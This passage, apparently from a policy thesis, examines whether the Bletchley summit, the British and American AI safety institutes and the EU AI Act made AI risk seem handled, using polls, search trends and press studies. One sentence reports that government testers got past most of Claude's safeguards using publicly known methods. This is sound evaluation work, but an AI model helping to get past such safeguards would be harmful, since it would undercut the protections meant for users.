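The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 focused more on catastrophic risk than the order did. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers explained that existing international bodies and national governments could best handle the harms AI was already causing.

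Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm and mentioned the problems of controlling them and aligning them with human intent. Five months earlier, researchers and company heads had made front-page news with a single sentence about extinction, and now governments were signing a milder version of it.

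*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* created no legal duties. Its central passage gives developers of the most powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages "all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability". The countries agreed to keep talking and to meet again in 2024.

The UK government (2023) called the declaration a "world-first agreement", which was true of its subject and signatories. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) used the word "landmark" but gave the summit's purpose as "to identify next steps". British officials oversold the agreement's importance, but they exaggerated less than Biden had because they did not claim that it forced companies to do anything.

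Prime Minister Rishi Sunak closed the summit by announcing that several governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. This agreement was also voluntary. In a speech the week before, Sunak had argued that Britain should not rush to regulate, and that governments first needed to be able to evaluate the technology themselves.

### The safety institutes

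A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched "the world's first AI Safety Institute" to build the public sector's ability to test models and do safety research. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported that the United States had announced its own institute at the Bletchley summit to evaluate the most advanced models.

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023 with an initial £100 million. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff. The American institute belonged to NIST, an agency that writes technical standards and has no power to enforce them on AI developers. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The British sum was not a yearly budget, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the American institute clearly had less money. It still attracted Paul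 Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to keep advanced AI under human control, who became its head of AI safety in April 2024.

Neither institute could demand access to a model, order a company to fix one or delay its release. Britain's was explicitly not a regulator. In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum that the White House described as a formal charter for the US institute, making it the centre of the government's work on testing advanced models. The memorandum gave the institute more standing within the government but no new power over companies, which only Congress could have granted.

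The institutes therefore depended on developers' goodwill, and for a while governments turned it into more detailed promises. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what level it would consider them intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

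On paper the Seoul commitments went further than the executive order, which did not prohibit any company from releasing a model. But each company set its own limits and judged whether it had crossed them, and no government could penalise a company for breaking its commitments. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation only when nearly the whole industry joined. The Seoul commitments came close to that level of participation among leading Western developers, but not among Chinese ones. If any voluntary pledge weakened the case for an AI law, this was a likely one, at least among people who knew about it. Probably few members of the public did.

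The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. The institutes examined whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development, and they also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Publicly known methods got past most of the safeguards tested.

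These tests were a real change, because at the start of 2023 no government had a team that could examine a leading model before its release. But the institutes gave their findings to the developers, who decided what to do about them. Someone who heard that the government now tested advanced AI might reasonably have assumed that it could also reject a model.

### How people received the policies

Hardly anyone outside government said the order had solved the problem. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, perhaps came closest. She called the order "quite comprehensive", but she was praising the number of subjects it covered, not saying it would be enough. *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter critical of exaggerated claims about AI, described the order as on balance good news for people who favour openness in AI development.

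Most people who responded to the executive order called it a first step. Patlan and Lau (2023), in *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*, found that civil society groups were largely positive but said more work was needed. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the order "a real step forward" and asked Congress to consider legislation. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed it but wanted more protection against harmful uses of AI by the police. Other critics of AI's current harms thought the order dealt too much with how people use AI and too little with how companies build it, or that it would be hard to enforce. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, so the order had evidently not persuaded them that the government was dealing with those harms adequately.

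Democrats in Congress responded in much the same way. Representative Zoe Lofgren applauded a "sweeping" order and argued that Congress had to consider further regulation (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Reacts to Biden Administration Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Senator Mark Warner supported the order and pushed for more laws. The trade publication MeriTalk made this its main news in *Eyes Turn to Congress for Action to Reinforce AI Order*, reporting that key lawmakers saw a pressing need for legislation to make the order last. At least in the first week, few of these lawmakers fit Kingdon's description of officials who feel they have solved a problem and move on.

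Companies were divided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the order as another critical step in governing AI, while NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, attacked it as red tape. The complaint that it went too far came mainly from such groups and from Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz said it "marks a retreat in U.S. leadership". After Commerce proposed the permanent reporting rule a year later, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. As with the banks that fought Elizabeth Warren, this opposition suggests that the order was more than a symbol, or that its opponents feared what might follow it.

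Bletchley got a cautious welcome among people worried about catastrophic risk. One participant in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write, graded the declaration's wording "maybe B+". The participant found it slightly better than expected and thought the number and importance of the signatories were very good, but noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or everyone dying. The participant hoped that agreements "with teeth" would follow.

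Bletchley's other critics thought it focused on the wrong problem. Before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations wrote to Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity because it neglected people AI was already affecting, such as workers. They were not asking for stronger action on extinction, so their dissatisfaction is weak evidence of whether the summit reassured people who were.

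### What a reader would have concluded

News reports generally described the policies as a beginning. The Associated Press story in PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (2023) called the order "an initial step" and an early set of guardrails that laws and international agreements could strengthen. Fortune (2023) noted that Congress was still in the early stages of debating safeguards. A lawyers' summary, JD Supra's *President Biden Issues Executive Order*, noted that the order was, by its own description, "only a first step". SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) similarly presented the Bletchley summit as the first in a series and mentioned the meetings planned in South Korea and France.

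Some of the coverage might even have alarmed people. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) opened by reporting that all these governments agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". That gave readers who had dismissed the spring's warnings as science fiction a reason to worry more.

Other reports were more reassuring than the facts justified. Michigan Public (2023) said Biden was setting new standards for safety tests, along with "a system for federal tests of major systems". Its description of the aim, "to try to establish oversight", was suitably tentative, but the order did not require federal tests of every major system. The PBS headline credited Biden with "creating rules for artificial intelligence development", although most of what followed was guidance. People who saw only a headline or a clip of Biden's speech would have had little reason to suspect that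 companies could still release whatever they built.

A careful reader would have learned that the government had made a start, that Congress still had to act and that another summit was coming, and would not have concluded that the problem was solved. Judging by the climate experiments, a modest message like this does less damage to support for stronger measures.

For AI risk to seem handled, people only had to believe that somebody was now dealing with it. Nearly all the coverage supported that belief, including the reports that stressed how much remained to be done. For someone who had wondered that spring whether any government was taking AI seriously, "a first step" by the United States and a declaration by 28 countries were a fairly good answer. News reports can't show whether such people then lost interest.

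The message became more reassuring in 2024, as officials moved from promising action to listing completed tasks. It probably also reached fewer people, since a finished guidance document is much less newsworthy than a presidential signing. The most reassuring account, the October fact sheet, which listed a hundred completed actions, came out a year after the order and six days before a presidential election, too late to explain any loss of interest in the winter after Bletchley.

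## The EU AI Act from political agreement to entry into force, 2023 to 2024

The AI Act goes further than Biden's order, because it obliges developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks they find and lets the European Commission fine those that don't. But none of these duties applied yet when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so anyone in Europe who felt reassured before then was reacting to news about a law with no requirements in effect.

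### From proposal to law

The AI Act was proposed before the public alarm about AI in 2023. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original proposal regulated AI according to its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, so only that part of the Act fits the usual sequence of public alarm followed by government action.

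The rules for foundation models were the most contested part of the Act. According to Silicon UK's *EU Countries Endorse AI Act, Due Next Month*, France, Germany and Italy wanted to let developers of these models regulate themselves, so that red tape would not put European companies at a disadvantage. The European Parliament thought the technology was too important to leave to self-regulation. The two sides reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks.

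The Act could still have failed. When the Council's Belgian presidency presented the final text on 24 January 2024, most governments withheld approval because they hadn't had time to study it. Some of the larger ones also objected to parts of it, and according to a report carried by cur.at, approval by the member states' ambassadors was not guaranteed. Germany agreed to support the text after the Free Democrats, a pro-business party in its governing coalition, dropped their objections. The ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February.

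Parliament passed the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, again unanimously, as JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reported.

### Six articles out of 113

Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It classes others as high-risk and allows them under conditions. These uses include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, and AI in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Providers of such systems must assess and reduce risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The high-risk rules also cover AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys, lifts, cableways and personal watercraft.

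Six of the Act's 113 articles make up the chapter on general-purpose models, though other chapters also cover supervising and fining their developers. All of these developers must meet some transparency and copyright requirements. The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk apply only to models with "systemic risk". The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

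The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and may then argue that the model is an exception. At the end of 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies developing such models at "a handful".

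These companies have four extra duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

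The second duty has no equivalent in Biden's order. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which no American agency could do under the order.

The Act's drafters considered catastrophic risks. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of an EU law but create no duties. One recital lists risks from the most capable models, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists discrimination and disinformation. The last risk listed is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", a serious disaster but far less severe than the extinction that Hinton and the company heads had warned of in May 2023.

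The rules do not specify how much risk is too much, and they let a developer do the testing itself. Both are obvious gaps to someone worried about extinction. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that trained a dangerously capable model and kept it in-house might therefore avoid the duties altogether, even though loss of control could begin inside the company.

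### Twenty months between the deal and the duties

The Act's requirements were to apply in stages. The original timetable was as follows.

| Date | What would apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties on companies yet. |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on certain uses, and a general duty on companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. |
| 2 May 2025 | No new duty, but the codes of practice for general-purpose models are due. |
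| 2 August 2025 | The duties on new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including those on high-risk uses such as hiring, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. |
| 2 August 2027 | The rules for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys. Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply by this date. |

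The first ban would apply nearly 14 months after the political agreement of December 2023, and the first duty on the most powerful models nearly 20 months after it. The Commission would not be able to fine a developer for breaking that duty until nearly 32 months after the agreement. In 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules further, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act gave companies years to bring older models into compliance. GPT-4, whose release set off the alarm about AI in spring 2023, was above the EU threshold by most estimates. Because it was already on the market, OpenAI had until August 2027, more than four years after its release, to make it comply, and hardly anyone would be using it by then.

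The delay had practical causes, since the Commission had to hire staff, member states had to appoint regulators, and nobody had yet written the technical standards. Because of it, any effect the Act had on public interest in 2024 came from its announcement. An announcement alone can have an effect, judging by Wlezien's findings on defence, where people reacted to the decision to spend and not to the spending itself.

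Companies can also change their behaviour before a duty takes effect, in which case the announcement would have had some real effect on safety. Most ordinary businesses in Germany did little. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, reported in *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) that 24 percent of companies had looked into the Act by September 2024 and another 24 percent had never heard of it. In Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024), 48.6 percent of firms had not seriously begun to prepare, even though the survey questioned managers who dealt with the subject. However, these were mostly companies that used AI, and the few that trained the largest models had more reason to prepare and far more lawyers.

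### How leaders and the press announced it

European leaders mostly talked about being first. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes its president, Ursula von der Leyen, calling the December deal "a historic moment" and the Act the "first-ever comprehensive legal framework" on AI. In the debate the day before Parliament's vote in March, Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, called it "the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence". That was not quite right, since binding Chinese rules on generative AI had taken effect the previous August. Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers approve world-first comprehensive AI regulation* reported that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wrote that Europe was "NOW a global standard-setter in AI".

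The press repeated the idea that the Act would influence other countries. In *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024), DW expected the rules to serve as a "global signpost" for other governments. In May, Belga News Agency reported in *EU's AI Act gets green light* that lawmakers called the rules historic and hoped they would set a global standard.

The Act was also reported as final more than once. DW reported Parliament's "final approval" in a March headline, and the Council announced its own "final green light" in May. Someone who followed the news casually could have heard in December, March, May and August that Europe now had an AI law. The repetition may have made the subject seem more settled each time, or it may have bored people.

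Very little of this concerned catastrophe, and a reader worried about extinction would have found hardly anything on the subject, reassuring or otherwise. The European Parliament's press release on the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, dealt at length with facial recognition, police exemptions and citizens' complaints. It had one sentence on the most powerful models, and its highlights mentioned "safeguards on general purpose artificial intelligence". Von der Leyen praised the Act for concentrating on "identifiable risks", a term most people would not use for losing control of a system that nobody has built yet.

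A reader with vaguer worries about AI might well have felt reassured. Von der Leyen spoke of "guaranteeing the safety and fundamental rights of people and businesses", a promise about as strong as any Biden made. Dragoş Tudorache, who had steered the Act with Benifei, said that "the EU has delivered", but he also called the Act a starting point and warned that much work remained on education, labour markets and warfare.

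The Parliament's release gave a simplified timetable in its closing paragraphs. It listed 36 months for high-risk systems, although most of those rules were due after 24. Readers who got that far would have known that the duties were still to come, though perhaps not which ones or when.

### The people who stayed involved

Rights groups did not think the Act had settled the matter. On the day of the March vote, the digital rights group Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement. Amnesty International and the network European Digital Rights also thought it too weak. They objected above all to the exceptions for police and border authorities. For example, the Act generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition, but permits it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

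Other groups were more pleased. In the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of the European Union Approves EU AI Act*, Karine Caunes, who directed the group's European branch, called the Act "a historic achievement" and then turned straight to making sure it would "fulfill its purpose". The Future of Life Institute, which unlike these groups was mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, also stayed involved with the Act. It had lobbied for rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and it maintains artificialintelligenceact.eu, the public guide to the Act's text.

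Many companies and some governments thought the Act went too far. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken signed an open letter warning that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. Two days after the December deal, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. These objections suggest that people who had read the text expected it to have real effects. They also kept up pressure to scale back the Act after it had passed.

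Most of the work on catastrophic risk moved to the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Act gives little detail on what counts as an adequate evaluation or an acceptable risk, and the code was meant to supply it. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that don't must show this another way.

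The AI Office invited people to help draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the opening meeting on 30 September, and the independent experts chairing the drafting published a first draft on 14 November. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

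This fits the handover to specialists better than anything that happened in the United States. Bengio and others who had raised the alarm in 2023 were now arguing over the wording of a technical document, which is much less likely to make the news than an open letter. But they did so because they thought the problem was unsolved. If this work led them to say less in public (and Bengio, at least, kept giving warnings), the Act would have reduced attention to catastrophic risk by keeping them busy, not by reassuring them.

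### Compliance and competitiveness

The European debate on AI had changed in tone between 2023 and late 2024. Consultancies and trade associations were surveying companies about their readiness for the Act. In September 2024, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi presented a report on European competitiveness, requested by the Commission, which argued that heavy regulation was holding back the EU's technology companies. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* described national and EU leaders as having adopted a stance of "regulation out, investment in" by the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

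It is hard to tell how much this changed what ordinary readers saw. Business surveys and leaders' speeches show that compliance and competitiveness took up more of the debate, but finding out whether newspapers published fewer articles about the dangers of AI would require counting them before and after the Act passed.

If coverage did turn in this direction, a belief that AI risk had been handled is not the most likely explanation. Leaders who wanted regulation removed were worried about what would be lost by regulating. That is closer to Downs's third stage, in which people discover that dealing with a problem means giving up something they value. The wider public had not moved with them. In a 2025 YouGov survey of seven EU countries, between 55 and 73 percent of people in each country said effective regulation mattered more than the development of AI.

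### How many Europeans had heard of the Act

Most Germans had not heard of the Act even after it entered into force. *Prevalence of generative AI in private and professional life 2024* (Schlude, Harles and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 German internet users that autumn and found that 64 percent had never heard of it. A Forsa survey of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, which represents technical inspection companies, put the figure at 72 percent, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. Dutch business owners were little better informed. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, a study by the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK), found that half of them did not know the law and 7 percent were well informed.

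In the German survey, 52 percent of people who had heard of the Act wanted stricter regulation of generative AI, compared with 59 percent of those who hadn't. With about 540 people in the first group and 960 in the second, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 5 points, so the 7-point gap is probably real.

The thermostatic model and perceived resolution would both predict this direction, but the effect is small. Only 36 percent had heard of the Act, so even if hearing of it caused the whole gap, it would have lowered overall demand for stricter rules by about 2.5 points, from 59 percent to the 56 percent the survey found. Even that is probably too high, because people who knew of the Act were better educated and more likely to have used generative AI, and either could make someone less keen on regulation.

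People who knew of the Act generally didn't think it had solved the problem either. Schlude and colleagues found that 53 percent of them expected it to be hard to put into practice, while 14 percent did not, and that 47 percent thought it would fail to keep up with the technology. But 44 percent expected it to strengthen the protection of personal rights, so many people apparently thought it would do some good without being enough. In the Forsa poll, 68 percent of Germans had little or no confidence that government policy would limit the harms of AI. Most of them had never heard of the Act, so they can't have based this view on it.

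A larger survey came close to asking whether people thought AI risk had been handled. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked people in 47 countries whether current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe. A third or less agreed in Germany, France, Ireland, Sweden and Finland. The same was true in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, which had no law like the AI Act. The Act evidently did not make people in these five EU countries feel much better protected, though some of them may have expected more from their governments to begin with. In Finland, 86 percent thought AI needed regulation, the highest share in the survey. Respondents could also believe that their government was dealing with the problem without thinking that it had done enough.

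The same survey found that concern about the risks of AI had risen since 2022 in nine of the 17 countries with earlier figures, and had fallen in none. It rose from 65 to 79 percent in Germany and from 67 to 85 percent in the Netherlands. These figures cover risks such as cyberattacks, job losses and misinformation, and don't single out extinction. The earlier survey also took place before ChatGPT came out, so concern could have peaked in 2023 and fallen back somewhat by the time the Act passed.

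## Attention and public concern after the policies, 2023 to 2024

Public interest in AI extinction was already fading when Biden signed the executive order. Google searches about existential risk from AI, meaning extinction or some equally permanent catastrophe, rose quickly in the spring of 2023 and were returning to their earlier level by late that year. The order was then only a few weeks old, and the European Parliament was still months from voting on the AI Act. Neither policy can have started the decline from the spring peak, though either could have sped it up or kept interest from recovering.

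People were still interested in AI and in what might go wrong with it. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after the spring alarm than between ChatGPT's release and the alarm, which is roughly the size of an ordinary swing in that topic. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation and those for "copyright" by 1.3, though many people look up copyright for reasons unrelated to AI. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell, but the other increases mean that general boredom with AI doesn't explain why people stopped looking up extinction. The drop may have been an ordinary return to normal, since two open letters, an article in *Time* and a famous resignation had pushed the subject into the news within eleven weeks, and no comparable run of events followed that summer.

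How far interest fell is harder to establish. Google Trends scales each search term to its own peak instead of reporting the number of searches, so a topic that rises from ten searches to a hundred has the same curve as one that rises from ten thousand to a hundred thousand. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the public responds to advances in AI, addressed this by standardising 20 AI-related search terms and extracting their shared movement. It then compared the result with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The two correlated at 0.57, but the comparison used only three surveys, and three pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly, in either direction, about 60 percent of the time. Searches are a plausible measure of attention, but this comparison adds very little support.

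Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. This can be consistent with a rise and fall in 2023, because a small bump looks large when the data are standardised and flat when charted beside a much bigger event. They argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, so they had some reason to stress how little the extinction warnings achieved. Still, if few people ever searched for the subject, the general public was paying it little attention to begin with, and most of the decline was probably among people who follow AI closely.

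Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero through the order, the summit and the passage of the Act. People can hear about a law on television without looking it up, but someone who had worried about AI in May and heard in November that the government had stepped in would have been likely to search for the term.

### What the newspapers covered

Newspaper coverage of AI in general rose sharply in 2023, according to *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. According to data in the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage six months after its release as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of bitcoin peaked.

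*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that coverage had become more focused on risk or more alarmist. Journalists also wrote more often about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what those were.

Extinction made up a small part of this coverage. Vicsek and colleagues read 208 articles from mid-2021 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries, found existential risk in 6.7 percent of its North American sample and 9.0 percent of its European one. In the North American sample, 50.9 percent of articles dealt with societal risks and 32.9 percent with legal and rights-related risks. An article could count in more than one category.

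*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers. From 2022 onwards, the pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks, such as job losses and misinformation, even though the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is a prominent voice in Sweden's AI debate.

These studies can't show when the decline happened, and some end just before the policies. The Swedish pieces end on 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the order. A study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, ends in September. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten technology sites and runs to July 2024. The number of AI articles peaked in May 2024, the month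 the Council approved the AI Act, and governance and regulation had become one of the leading topics. But the study's software, which finds topics by looking for words that tend to occur together, did not identify extinction as a topic, so the study can't show whether stories about extinction gave way to others.

Nobody appears to have published a monthly count of articles on catastrophic AI risk from January 2023 to December 2024, which would help show whether the policies affected coverage. If the count fell at a steady rate from June 2023, the order and the summit made no visible difference. If it fell faster from December, they might have. November would be hard to interpret because the summit must have produced a burst of articles. The news studies show that AI coverage was growing while governments adopted these policies, and that extinction was a minor part of it.

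### The commentators' verdicts

In November 2023, commentators began to say that the people worried about catastrophe had lost, and most of the reasons they gave had nothing to do with government. Eighteen days after Biden signed the order, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) reported that many people thought the firing had to do with the board's worries about AI risk. Most of the staff demanded Altman's return, and within days the company agreed to it. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, concluded that "the utopians are in the driver's seat". If talk of catastrophe dropped that winter, the failed firing could explain the drop at least as well as the order, and monthly data could hardly separate their effects.

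Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* appeared in May 2024, the week that Ilya Sutskever, one of the board members who had voted to fire Altman, left OpenAI. It attributed the defeat partly to money, much of which was now held by people who wanted to build faster. It also said that disaster had come to seem far-fetched as the public got used to the limits and frustrations of existing AI tools. The article described Biden's order as only starting to have some impact, and the government as "still trying to pass a building code" while the industry put up the house. It did not suggest that government had taken the problem over.

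Three months later, not everyone thought existential fears had been defeated. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) remarked on how quickly such fears had become respectable. Helen Toner, another member of the board that fired Altman, had reason to know how contested they were. In December the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of warnings about extinction, wrote in Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* (2024) that the panic had peaked that year and then fallen. She attributed the fall to a backlash against overreach, mainly the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. On this account, the AI Act reduced alarm because people came to regret the regulation, not because they trusted it.

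Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter from shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, comes closest to claiming that policy made AI risk seem handled. It described the safety debate as "much cooler" than a year earlier and said one reason was that "Team Safety got a lot of what they wanted". Governments now took the subject seriously, and leading companies were submitting their most powerful models to the British or American safety institute for testing. The newsletter argued that anyone who didn't want to bomb computing clusters should be reasonably happy with the progress on regulation.

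That is how somebody who wasn't worried about catastrophe thought worried people ought to feel, and it doesn't show that they did. The newsletter listed several other causes. Safety research had produced results that weren't very frightening, and many predictions of dangerous capabilities had not come true. Companies needed revenue, and as Trump's return became likelier they had less to gain from sounding worried.

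None of these writers measured the decline, and the dates they suggest are more than a year apart. They were mostly describing Silicon Valley, investors and Washington, while the search data describe the public. There may well have been two declines. The public's interest, never large, was falling by late 2023, too early for the policies to have started the decline. The argument among insiders seems to have cooled during 2024, when the order, the institutes and the Act were in place or nearly so. The policies could have contributed to that later decline, and insiders were the people most likely to know about them.

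### Whether the government had done enough

Soon after Biden signed the order, three quarters of voters in one poll wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, while 18 percent thought it had already done enough and 6 percent thought it had done too much. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order* reports the results of the online survey of 1,132 registered voters, which had a margin of error of 3.8 points. The announcement gives no dates for the interviews but calls the order new. In the same poll, 69 percent supported the order and 15 percent opposed it.

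Since 69 and 75 add up to 144, at least 44 percent of these voters supported the order and also wanted the government to do more. Their support did not mean they thought AI risk was handled. Only the 18 percent who said "enough" gave an answer that fits perceived resolution well.

The poll doesn't rule out perceived resolution, because someone who wants the government to do more may still be relieved that it has started, and stop reading about AI. The poll also has no earlier result for comparison, so demand for more regulation could have fallen to 75 percent from a higher level, as the thermostatic model predicts.

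The sponsor is not neutral either. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, the announcement of a later survey, describes the organisation as a think tank that advocates oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks. Its core mission is to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation. Some of its questions favour the answer it wants. In the survey about the order, for example, voters had to choose between restricting AI's potentially dangerous capabilities and expanding access while lowering prices. Only 15 percent chose wider access, which is unsurprising because the question had just called the capabilities potentially dangerous. The question about whether government had done enough is fairer, but other questions in the same survey could have influenced the answers.

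Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, from November 2023, had no such sponsor and also found support for the order's ideas. More than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favoured standards for testing whether AI systems are safe, and similar shares backed cooperation with other countries and guidance on detecting AI-generated content. The parties differed on federal funding for AI research, which 60 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans wanted to increase. Ipsos did not ask whether the ideas in the order were enough, and its write-up called the order's likely impact "a little unclear".

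Because supporters of both parties agreed on most of these measures, few Americans in late 2023 could have used the shortcut that Atkinson and colleagues described, which was to infer that AI policy was tightening just because a Democrat was president. Most could have known about the tightening only if they had heard about it.

The AI Policy Institute polled voters again on 13 December 2023, six weeks after the order and four days after the EU reached political agreement on the AI Act. The poll surveyed 1,222 people and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. After reading a description of the Act, 48 percent thought the EU should pass it, 13 percent thought it shouldn't, and 39 percent had no clear view. Asked about the United States, 64 percent said the country needed similar regulation, with testing requirements for powerful models. Biden's order had already required companies to report their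 test results, so these voters either did not know that or did not think it was enough. Neither would be expected if the order had made them feel that the risk was under control.

By March 2024 Americans were still more pessimistic than optimistic about AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked 1,145 adult citizens between 18 and 21 March what effects AI would have on society, and 44 percent said negative, 29 percent positive and 18 percent neither, with the rest unsure. The question covered AI's effects in general, so someone who expects job losses but no catastrophe would also answer "negative".

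These polls can't be combined into a trend, because wanting more regulation, wanting European regulation and wanting limits on training are three different opinions. In the first AI Policy Institute survey, 75 percent wanted the government to do more, and six weeks later, in December, 64 percent wanted regulation like the EU's. Comparing those answers gives a fall, as the thermostatic model predicts, of 11 points, nearly twice the margin of error on the difference. But in the same December survey, 75 percent said the government should restrict what companies can do when they train AI models, and comparing that answer with the first survey gives no change.

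### Pew's repeated question

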